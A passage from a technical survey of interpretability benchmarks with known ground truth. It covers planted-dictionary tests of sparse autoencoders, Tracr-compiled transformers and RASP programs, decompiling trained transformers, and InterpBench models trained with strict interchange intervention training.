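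Researchers rank SAEs for language models by indirect scores, such as how well a few latents detect a concept. With a planted dictionary, they can check whether higher-scoring SAEs recover more of its features.

For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity. He added a perfect SAE, built directly from the 4,096 most common planted directions and the features' exact values. A good score should rank the trained SAEs roughly by how well they recover the planted features, and put the perfect SAE first.

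Sparse probing did fairly well. It trains a classifier on a small number of latents and measures how accurately the classifier detects a concept. For concepts that combined two or three planted features, such as "both are on", the score with 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the SAEs' matched similarity. For single features, though, nearly every SAE scored above 99% while matched similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

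Spurious correlation removal did much worse. This metric starts with a classifier trained on data in which two concepts always occur together, removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. When Chanin removed 10 latents, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with matched similarity, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect SAE. When he removed 500, the correlation was −0.64, so SAEs with better directions tended to score lower.

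A related score, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing the latents that matter most for detecting one class harms detection of that class more than detection of similar classes. With 10 latents removed, the score had essentially no correlation with matched similarity. It was more closely related to recovery when the test used rare features that the SAEs were too small to cover.

The exact correlations should not be taken too seriously, because they depend on the generator. Across plausible variants of the generator, the correlation for spurious correlation removal with 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A real model, Gemma-2-2B, provides separate evidence against both scores. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as Chanin trained SAEs on the model's activations, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse.

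Scores based on language cannot be tested on planted activations because there is no text for a latent to respond to. Korznikov and colleagues instead checked some of these scores on Gemma-2-2B by training SAEs with some components fixed at random values, or with each latent's direction kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions almost never lies that close to a given feature.

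The constrained SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones. Their best scores were 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, on how well verbal descriptions predicted a latent's firing, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing specific facts in the model's output. Ordinary SAEs were significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons on the last two measures, so training does help. But a high score alone is little evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

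### Whether recovery was possible

The test seems unfair because it requires finding 3,200 features in samples of only 100 numbers each. If no method could pass it, we would learn nothing about SAEs from their failure.

Finding the directions from many samples is a separate problem from working out which features are on in a single sample when the directions are already known.

For a single sample, the answer is unique in principle. If two different sets of 20 features produced the same vector, the difference between the two sums would be a combination of at most 40 directions that equals zero. Random directions don't allow this in 40 or more dimensions, and here there are 100. But there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 features from 3,200, too many to try.

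Efficient methods need more dimensions. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) draw on compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If k of d features are on, suitable nonlinear methods need about

C·k·ln(d/k)

dimensions, where C is a constant. In their own simulations, recovery changed from poor to good at around C = 2. The table applies the formula to the settings described in this section, and to one of theirs.

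| Setting | Features | On at a time | Needed if C = 1 | Needed if C = 2 | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features, SAEs of matching size | 3,200 | 20 | 102 | 203 | 100 |
| Correlated and nested features | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 420 | 768 |
| Smallest of the 768-dimensional dictionaries | 3,072 | 60 | 236 | 472 | 768 |
| Largest of the 768-dimensional dictionaries | 12,288 | 60 | 319 | 639 | 768 |
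| Small simulation at the transition | 100 | 10 | 23 | 46 | 47 |

The suspicion about the 100-dimensional test is therefore partly right. By this estimate, the test has about half the dimensions needed to read off the active features reliably, even for someone who knows every feature's direction. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, the same estimate allows only about eight to be active at once.

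But that objection doesn't explain why three SAE types recovered almost nothing when all features were equally common, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same data. Each direction recurs in many samples, so a method can learn it from all of them together even if it cannot decode every sample correctly. The objection is stronger for the version with unequal frequencies, where no SAE recovered even half the features and the rarest may have appeared too few times for any method to learn them.

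The test may also be harder than the situation it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have 32 latents per dimension. Their main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, 160 of them active, in 2,304 dimensions. If the model had that many features and that many were active, the formula with C = 2 would require about 1,960 dimensions, fewer than the model has. The toy version has the same ratio of features to dimensions but many more active features per dimension. Nobody knows the true numbers for Gemma, so this comparison is only suggestive.

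A linear readout needs even more dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a bound for this case that grows as (k²/ln k)·ln(d/k), which gives about 680 dimensions for the 3,200 features and about 2,000 for those in SynthSAEBench. Yet linear probes did very well on SynthSAEBench with only 768 dimensions. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to readouts that work for every possible combination of active features. The probes only had to work on combinations that the generator typically produced.

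### Giving a method the true dictionary

An oracle baseline is a more direct way to check whether a particular test is fair than formulas with unknown constants, which can't settle the question. The researcher gives a method the planted dictionary, so it only has to work out which features are on. If it succeeds, the samples contain enough information, and superposition can't explain an SAE's failure on them.

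Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA for this. For each sample, it starts with every feature off and repeatedly adjusts their values to reduce the reconstruction error, while a penalty pushes small values back to zero. Formally, it looks for the feature values z that minimise

½·‖h − Dz‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|,

where the columns of D are the known directions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary SAE instead learns a fixed encoder that estimates all the values in a single pass.

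They tested dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 features and withheld some combinations of features from training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. When given the true dictionary, FISTA estimated feature values that had an average correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones. On new combinations, a classifier trained on FISTA's estimates was about 97% accurate at predicting a label that depended on one feature. SAEs did much worse, and FISTA's results show that this failure was not inherent to the data.

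To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's learned directions but replaced its encoder with FISTA. This made little difference because the directions were wrong.

Choi and colleagues made the same replacement under a wider range of conditions, and their results show that a better encoder helps only once the dictionary is roughly right. With 3,072 equally common features, a plain SAE had found nearly the right directions, and replacing its encoder raised the correlation with the true feature values from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, its directions were poor, and the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17.

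An oracle shows that the features can be read by someone who knows their directions, but not that the directions could be learned from the samples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried to learn them, by alternating between FISTA and small corrections to the dictionary. With 100 features, increasing the training set to 1,000 samples raised this method's correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98, and SAEs did not match that however much data they had. With 10,000 features, the method reached only about 0.3.

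The gap is smaller for the settings that Choi and colleagues used. Their method, ConSDL, also alternates between the two steps, but after FISTA has selected the active features, it re-estimates their strength to correct for the shrinkage caused by the penalty. It also discourages near-duplicate directions from being active on the same sample. Without access to the planted dictionary, it recovered the directions and the feature values almost perfectly in all 16 settings, which combined four dictionary sizes with four degrees of inequality in how common the features were. SAEs failed in several of those settings, even though ConSDL's results show that the task was possible. All 16 settings are well within the limit in the table, so it is still unknown whether ConSDL would work with 3,200 unequally common features in 100 dimensions.

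Choi and colleagues also found that methods whose dictionaries agreed more across training runs tended to recover more of the planted directions, with a correlation of 0.90. This could be useful for real networks, where researchers can measure agreement but not recovery. Agreement is only indirect evidence, though, since a method could make the same mistake in every run.

### Activations as sparse sums of directions

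All these experiments assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, but a real network may store some features differently. If it represents hue as a point on a circle, as in the earlier example, an SAE can only approximate it with several latents around the circle. No single latent would be the correct match for hue, so matched similarity and F1 would not be clearly defined.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows how strongly a language model's features correlate. They describe their benchmark as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when the assumption is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable as long as the planted data is also easier than real activations in other respects, but the 100-dimensional test suggests it may not be. They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the assumption.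 Their results do show that SAEs have problems even when the assumption holds, but real activations could violate the assumption as well.

Even data that fits the assumption can lack an important property of real activations. In some networks, certain dimensions have large values that hardly change from one input to the next. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, noticed that SAEs trained on such networks often have many dead latents, which never fire. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

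Simon and colleagues suspected that the constant offset was keeping latents at zero. Before training, a latent responds to both the offset and the variation between inputs. If its direction points away from a large offset, its total input is always negative and it stays at zero. They derived that, over 100,000 samples, the share of latents that can never rise above zero is about Φ(−4.26/γ). Here γ is the size of the offset divided by the size of the variation, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The share is almost zero for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. A TopK SAE loses additional latents that never rank among the strongest.

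Tests on synthetic activations with a planted offset of adjustable size confirmed the formula. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

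## Transformers compiled from programs

A compiler writes the weights of a compiled network from a program, so researchers know in advance which parts of the network its output depends on. They can then check whether an interpretability method finds those parts. They can't run this check on planted activations, which have no output.

### A programming language for transformers

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. These lists make up the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it. Attention layers, which consist of attention heads, move information between positions, while MLP layers process each position separately.

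In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) turned these two kinds of layer into a small programming language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Its variables are sequence operations, which are functions that convert the input into another sequence of the same length. The two built-in operations are `tokens`, which returns the input, and `indices`, which returns the position numbers, starting from 0.

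A RASP program can change each entry of a sequence separately, as an MLP layer would. To combine information from several positions, it needs two more operations, which together act as an attention head. `select` records which pairs of positions meet a condition, and `aggregate` then gives each position the average of the values at the positions selected for it.

The main example used by Lindner and colleagues is a program called frac_prevs, which computes the share of tokens so far that are "x":

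```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The program is easy to evaluate by hand. For the input "xacx", it gives these values:

| Position | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected by prevs | 1st | 1st and 2nd | 1st to 3rd | all four |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

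At the third position, for example, the program averages 1, 0 and 0.

### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, but did not produce the weights. Tracr produces them in six steps.

1. It traces the program and builds a graph of which variables depend on which. For frac_prevs, `tokens` leads to is_x, and is_x and `indices` lead to the output.
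2. It works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. With at most four letters, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
3. It translates each operation into its own piece of network. The test for "x" becomes a small MLP, and the select and aggregate operations become an attention head.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers. Attention and MLP layers alternate, starting with attention. The test for "x" has to come before the head that uses its result, so it goes in the first MLP layer and the head goes in the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the second MLP layer have nothing to do.
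5. It lays out the residual stream. Each variable gets its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others, and keeps them through every layer.
6. It combines the pieces in each layer and writes the final weight matrices.

The resulting network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input embeddings, which record the token and its position, along with a start-of-sequence marker and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Tracr stores a variable either as a category, with one dimension per possible value, or as a number in a single dimension. Here the tokens and positions are categories, and is_x and frac_prevs are numbers.

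A head in a real transformer always gives every position some attention, because a position with score s gets a share proportional to eˢ. Tracr therefore uses extreme scores, which by default are 100 for a selected position, 50 for the start marker and 0 for an unselected position. A selected position outweighs the start marker by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so the average is practically exact. When a position selects nothing, nearly all the attention goes to the start marker, which serves as a fallback.

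A researcher knows the correct answers to many questions about this network in advance. A method for finding circuits should return the first MLP layer and the second attention layer, and leave out the two idle layers. Interventions also have predictable results. Suppose a researcher runs the network on "xacx" and, after the first MLP layer, replaces is_x at the first position with its value from an input that starts with "a". The values of is_x become 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the output should change to 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. Lindner and colleagues report that Conmy and colleagues have since used Tracr to evaluate a method that finds circuits automatically.

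### Two programs for one label

Compiled networks can also show whether a method distinguishes a feature the network computes from one that merely correlates with the label. Suppose the label is 1 when a string contains both "a" and "b", and "c" happens to occur in exactly those strings. The two programs below are illustrative, and their scores come from arithmetic, not an experiment. In both, `every` selects all positions.

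```
# two-letter program
has_a = aggregate(every, tokens == "a") > 0
has_b = aggregate(every, tokens == "b") > 0
label = has_a and has_b

# c-only program
label = aggregate(every, tokens == "c") > 0
```

Both programs label every available string correctly. Once compiled, they give a positive and a negative control, since a good method should find that the two-letter network computes "contains a" and that the c-only network doesn't. Tracr merges some consecutive elementwise steps, so anyone who built this pair would have to check that has_a remains a separate variable.

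Suppose each string has four letters in random order. The letters "a" and "b" each appear in half the strings, independently. "a", "b" and "c" each occur at most once, and "d" fills the remaining places. A researcher then fits a linear probe for "contains a" to the activations after the last layer.

| Information the probe receives | Two-letter network | c-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over all four letters | 100% | 100% |
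| Activations at the last letter | 100% | 81% |
| For comparison: only the label | 75% | 75% |
| For comparison: only the last letter | 69% | 69% |
| For comparison: the label and the last letter | 81% | 81% |

The probe scores 100% on the c-only network because Tracr never erases the input embeddings. One dimension of the residual stream records whether the token at that position is an "a", and it keeps that value through every layer. Its average over the four letters is 1/4 for strings that contain an "a" and 0 for all others, so the probe can detect an "a" even though the network never uses that information.

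Restricting the probe to the last letter helps, but the 81% score could still mislead a researcher. It beats a baseline that uses only the label and one that uses only the last letter, but it only equals a baseline that uses both. A fair baseline has to combine everything the layer would hold even if the network had never computed the feature.

An interchange intervention separates the two networks more clearly. If a researcher runs the two-letter network on a string with both letters and replaces has_a at the output position with its value from a string without an "a", the answer changes from 1 to 0. In the c-only network, overwriting the record of "a" at every position does not affect the answer.

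Overwriting that record in the two-letter network after the first MLP layer also has no effect, because the network has already copied the information into another variable. A careless researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use "contains a". The researcher has to intervene on the copy that later layers read, and in a compiled network they can look up which one that is.

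A held-out combination would also distinguish the two networks, as in the dSprites tasks. For a string with "a" and "b" but no "c", only the two-letter network outputs 1. But a researcher would only think to test such a string if they already suspected that "c" mattered.

### Compressing a compiled network

Tracr's networks use far more dimensions than they need. To make them more realistic, and to study superposition in networks with a known algorithm, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream from D dimensions to a smaller number, d. They trained a single matrix W to translate between the original and compressed streams, and left all the other weights as Tracr had compiled them.

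Training minimised the average of

L_out + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖².

L_out measures the error in the final output, hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original network, and ĥᵢ is the corresponding output in the compressed network. The second term penalises differences between the two at any layer, which should in principle encourage the compressed network to keep the same algorithm.

The frac_prevs network worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 to see what the compression had kept. The variables that matter for the output, including is_x and frac_prevs, mostly had separate dimensions. The records of "a", "b" and "c", which the program never needs, had disappeared. The position numbers shared dimensions, and their directions were not at right angles, as expected with superposition, since no token is in two positions at once. The embeddings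 of is_x and the input record of "x" also overlapped, presumably because they carry nearly the same information.

Lindner and colleagues compared their procedure with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the greatest variance. Unlike their procedure, principal component analysis did not single out the variables the task needs. Similarity scores for trained networks had the same problem.

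Compression would probably also remove the unused record of "a" from the c-only network if the space were small enough, and the probe would then no longer get its misleading score of 100%. Ravichander and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shrank trained networks.

The other case, a program called sort_unique, was less successful. It sorts a list of distinct numbers by first counting how many numbers are smaller than each one. For the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are the numbers' positions in the sorted list. The program stores these counts in a variable called target_pos, and an attention head then moves each number to its position.

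Attention computes averages, so counting takes two steps. The head attends equally to the w smaller numbers and to the start marker, so the marker gets a share x = 1/(1 + w) of the attention. An MLP layer then recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. For the number 30 in the example, the marker's share is 1/3 and the count is 2.

After compression, the sorting network was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to target_pos, which the compiled network stores as a category, with one dimension for each possible position. The compressed network seems to store it as a number in a single dimension.

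The program therefore no longer described the network exactly. The change also affects tests of linear probes. With three possible positions, a linear probe can easily detect "goes in the middle" when each position has its own dimension. It can't when the positions are stored as 0, 1 and 2 along a line, because no single threshold separates 1 from both 0 and 2. A researcher who still relied on Tracr's description would wrongly count this as a failure of the probe, when the network no longer stores that category in its own dimension.

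Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for using compressed networks as references, but also an opportunity to learn which encodings networks tend to learn. Both descriptions seem right. The compressed network was explicitly trained to preserve the layer outputs, but its encoding changed anyway. This is a good reason to check any trained network, however brief its training, before treating the original program as its ground truth.

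### TracrBench and recent uses

A method could get two or three hand-picked examples right by luck, so a serious test needs many compiled networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs and their compiled weights in *TracrBench*. They first asked GPT-4 to write each program. It succeeded on 49, and they wrote the rest by hand.

Every program had to run without errors, give the right output on 1,000 test inputs, pass Tracr's own validator and compile into weights. The compiled transformer then had to give the right output on the same inputs. This last check is worthwhile because Tracr does not translate every working program into an equivalent network. Most of the programs are simple, with 3 to 10 calls to RASP functions, but one has 43. The largest transformers have 2.7 million parameters.

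Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because its weights look so different from those of trained networks. Lindner and colleagues likewise consider success on compiled networks a minimum requirement.

Some recent projects start with compiled networks and retrain them to look more natural. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) presents a system that locates circuits in unfamiliar networks. Training it required many networks with known circuits, so the paper took 30 cases from TracrBench and trained new transformers to carry out the same computations, following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench. Only 8 of the 30 passed a check on how well they reproduced the original.

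Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, asked whether one can tell that two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. They needed networks that gave the same answers by different known methods, which ordinary training can't guarantee, so they wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two detect duplicates by counting.

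They compiled each program and used the result to produce 100 retrained variants with different architectures and weights, all meant to carry out that program. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Their score, congruity, uses a kind of representational similarity based on how well a linear transformation can convert one network's activations into another's. Each comparison asks whether a network is closer to a variant of itself or to the other network. If s is the number of times its own variant is at least as close, out of 2n comparisons, then

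congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If a network's own variant is always closer, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If the two are equally likely to be closer, s is about n and the congruity is about 1, so similarity alone can't distinguish the networks.

Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. The 0.43 average seems to include each sorting program's comparison with itself. If so, the average between different sorting programs was lower.

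This is a better use of similarity than comparing a network with a single reference, because the score accounts for how much networks with the same algorithm vary. The result is also persuasive because the right grouping was known beforehand. But the test covers only one task, and the retraining method may make variants of a program more alike than independently trained networks would be.

Sun and Toneva then applied congruity to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier research that found the two families use different circuits for the task. The reference here, though, is other researchers' interpretation of trained networks rather than a compiled program.

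### What training finds instead

Compiled networks are easier to interpret than trained ones for several reasons. Each variable has its own entries in the residual stream, so a researcher can read it directly. Most weights are zero. Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, a step in most transformers that rescales the activations at each position. Each attention head gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest, whereas heads in language models can weight positions unevenly.

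Some of these differences would be easy to reduce. For example, Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with single entries. Other differences are more fundamental. RASP describes exact algorithms, while parts of a language model often only make some next words more likely and others less. A person also has to write the program, which excludes tasks that nobody knows how to program.

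The most important difference from trained networks is that nothing in a compiled network is learned. The compiled network shows one way a transformer could compute a label, but training may find another.

Weiss and colleagues tested this by training ordinary transformers on eight tasks for which they had written RASP programs. They gave each transformer the number of layers and heads its program required. The best of four training runs reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of the tasks and 96% on the eighth. The programs were also a good guide to the size needed. On string reversal, for example, removing one of the two layers reduced average accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%.

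The programs were much less reliable as descriptions of what the transformers had learned. The resemblance was clearest on two tasks. For counting how often each token occurs in an input with a start marker, the trained attention head closely matched the program. For reversing a string, the second layer matched, but the first seemed to compute the string's length differently.

For sorting, however, the RASP program needs two layers, but transformers with one layer were 99% accurate. They spread their attention almost evenly over the input. Weiss and colleagues concluded that these transformers counted how often each possible token occurred and worked out the sorted list from the counts, which is feasible when there are few possible tokens. A researcher who used the compiled sorting program as a reference for such a network would look for a variable like target_pos and probably not find one,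 but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had not learned to sort.

Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on three of the harder tasks, including sorting, with an extra penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns. These transformers were over 99% accurate and had attention patterns similar to the program's. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn these programs, though training on the task alone may produce a different solution.

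### Extracting programs from trained transformers

Researchers can also work in reverse and try to recover a program from a network. Early attempts used networks compiled by Tracr, for which the correct program was known. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, applied the idea to small transformers trained in the ordinary way.

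The first step is to rewrite the transformer as a program in a version of RASP whose attention can be uneven, as in real transformers. The rewriting is exact if layer normalisation can be replaced with a fixed linear operation. But the program is enormous, because it contains a variable for every path that information can take through the layers.

Huang and colleagues then simplify the program. They remove the parts whose removal barely changes the output, and replace the remaining matrices with simple rules, such as "attend to the previous position", where this works. They consider the result a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted during training.

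For a four-layer transformer trained to find the most common letter in a string, the initial program had 16,201,616 lines. It was simplified to 3 lines, which count the letters and pick the one with the highest count. The initial program for a one-layer transformer trained on the same task had 56 lines and was also simplified to 3.

Huang and colleagues expected to find short programs only in transformers that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, and the results mostly agreed. They recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which transformers could handle longer inputs, and for none of the three on which transformers failed to do so. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, they recovered programs for 9 of the 14 on which transformers could handle longer inputs, and for none of the other three.

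This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce simple algorithms, at least in small transformers trained on simple tasks. Failure to recover a program is harder to interpret. For the five unsuccessful languages, the networks handled longer inputs but did not yield a short program. For one of these languages, correctly nested brackets up to three deep, the replacement of layer normalisation failed, so the limits of the method might explain some of the failures.

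The recovered programs also show how much an algorithm can depend on how a task is set up. One transformer had to write out a sorted list one number at a time, so its program only has to find the smallest number larger than the last one written. It doesn't need to work out every number's final position in advance, as Tracr's sorting program does.

Another approach is to change the architecture so that programs are easier to extract. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that learns to make discrete choices during training, so that they could convert its parts into readable code. The network is trained, so its algorithm is not known in advance, but its design restricts which algorithms it can learn. The extracted programs may therefore be weak evidence of how an ordinary transformer would do the same task.

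Once someone has a program, they may be able to check it automatically. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents one method for verifying programs in C-RASP, a related language based on counting, and another for constructing such programs from examples.

### When several explanations fit

Huang and colleagues note that the program they recover can depend on how strongly they penalise long programs, although in practice different penalties often give similar programs. This raises the question of whether a network has a single correct explanation.

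Méloux and colleagues studied a small XOR network and found 85 sub-networks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations, which assign a logical operation such as AND or OR to every unit. That makes about 45,500 explanations in total. Using interchange interventions, they also found 159 perfect matches between the network and the two candidate algorithms.

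As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had only one interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they question whether an explanation having one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject it for a completely different one. They suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. Another option is to accept several explanations, as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it.

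Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after about four operations. This is a point in favour of using component-trained networks as references, since they must also produce several outputs.

These results come from tiny networks with simple tasks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 perfect sub-networks in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem does not seem to disappear as soon as networks grow.

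Compiled networks reduce this ambiguity but do not remove it. The frac_prevs network has two idle layers, and a circuit can include or omit either one without changing the output. At least four circuits are therefore equally good if the only criterion is reproducing the output. Choosing the smallest gives the intended answer here because Tracr built the network with few redundant parts.

The program determines the compiled network's weights, which no explanation of a trained network does. But another explanation could pass every test of how the compiled network behaves under intervention. A benchmark that accepts only the original program would score that explanation as wrong, even if it described the network equally well.

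## Networks trained to carry out a known circuit

Compiled networks have known algorithms, but their weights look very different from trained weights. Researchers can get more ordinary weights by training a network to match a chosen algorithm. The network has to match both the algorithm's answers and how those answers change when someone swaps an internal value.

### Turning a test into a training objective

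In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) turned the interchange intervention test described earlier into a training method called interchange intervention training (IIT).

The researcher first writes down an algorithm with named variables. An alignment then pairs each variable with a part of the network, such as one unit or one attention head. Each training step uses two inputs, a base b and a source s:

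1. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable V the value it has on the source.
2. Run the network on the base, but give the part aligned with V the activation it has on the source.
3. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the algorithm's.

Let IntInv(M, b, s, V) be the output of M on input b when V takes its value from s. If A is the algorithm, N the network and Π(V) the part of N aligned with V, the loss is

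Σ Loss(IntInv(A, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V))),

summed over pairs of inputs. Loss is any ordinary measure of the difference between two outputs. If the sum is zero, every swap of an aligned part has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. Training rarely gets that far, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

### One training step on the AND task

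Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network for AND. In terms of the earlier example, where f1 is "square" and f2 is "left half", its two units are

u1 = 0.45·f1 + 0.05·f2 and u2 = 0.05·f1 + 0.50·f2,

and it answers 1 when u1 + u2 − 1 is above zero. It labels all four combinations correctly. The alignment pairs u1 with f1 and u2 with f2. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each unit there are 32 possible swaps, and 26 of them give the right answer, an interchange accuracy of 81.25%.

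In one of the six failures, the base is a circle on the left and the source is a square on the right. Taking f1 from the source makes a square on the left, so the answer should be 1. But u1 is 0.45 on the source and u2 is 0.50 on the base, so the total is −0.05 and the answer is 0. No drawing puts the network in this state, so training on drawings and labels alone would never correct the error directly.

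A single training step on this swap fixes all six failures. The published weights match a step of size 0.1 on the usual log loss. Before the step, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4875, so the error is 0.5125, and the step adds about 0.051 to the bias and to the two main input weights.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from f1 to u1 | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| Weight from f2 to u2 | 0.50 | 0.5512 |
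| Weights from f2 to u1 and from f1 to u2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Output weights of u1 and u2 | 1 and 1 | 1.0231 and 1.0256 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.9488 |
| Total for the failed swap | −0.05 | 0.13 |

The cross weights of 0.05 did not change, because f2 is 0 on the source and f1 is 0 on the base. Unit u1 therefore still carries a trace of f2, like the leaky concept units described earlier. The trace is too small to change any answer, so the interchange accuracy is still 100%. A perfect score shows that a unit plays the right causal role, but not that it holds only its own feature.

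### Components outside the alignment

IIT swaps only the parts included in the alignment. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that the rest of the network can still affect the output. Their example is a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2 using only one node.

Suppose node P computes 3x + 2, nodes Q and R both compute x, and the output is P + Q − R. The alignment covers only P. The table shows the swaps for a base input of 1 and a source input of 4.

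| Node swapped | Network's output | Output if only P mattered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 |
| P | 14 | 14 |
| Q | 8 | 5 |
| R | 2 | 5 |

The network always gives the right answer, and swapping P always has the predicted effect, so the IIT loss is zero. But Q and R also affect the output, and they seem inactive only because their effects normally cancel. If a circuit-finding method returned Q, a benchmark based on the intended circuit would wrongly count it as an error.

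Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a second loss for the parts that the alignment leaves out. If U is such a part and y_b is the correct output for the base, the strictness loss is

Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U)).

Swapping U should leave the answer unchanged, and the loss penalises any difference. In the example, the swaps of Q and R would each produce an error of 3. A third loss is the ordinary one on the network's answers when nothing is swapped.

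Swapping one outside part at a time can miss backups. If three outside parts hold copies of the same value and the network uses the majority value, changing any one of them has no effect. For their later models, Gupta and colleagues therefore chose each outside part with probability one half and swapped all the chosen parts together.

### InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. Eighty-five of them carry out programs compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench. The tasks include computing frac_prevs, removing consecutive duplicates and detecting spam keywords.

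The remaining transformer performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences with the right name, as in the "Anna and Tom" example. Its algorithm is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers proposed for GPT-2 Small. One step finds the repeated name, another passes it on, and a third raises the scores of all the other names.

In the Tracr cases, each attention head in the compiled network corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each compiled MLP corresponds to the new network's MLP in the same layer. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are outside the circuit by design.

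Gupta and colleagues based their evaluation on 16 main Tracr models and the name-completion model. They trained the 16 Tracr models until interchange accuracy and strict interchange accuracy both reached 100% on validation data. Interchange accuracy is measured on swaps inside the circuit, and strict interchange accuracy is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Most of the 69 models added later fall just short of 100% on at least one of the two measures.

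When Gupta and colleagues trained models on the same 16 tasks without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often affected the output. With the strictness loss, swapping an outside component changed at most 1% of outputs in 14 of the 16 models. The worst case was frac_prevs, where swapping one outside component still changed 9% of outputs by 0.05 or more.

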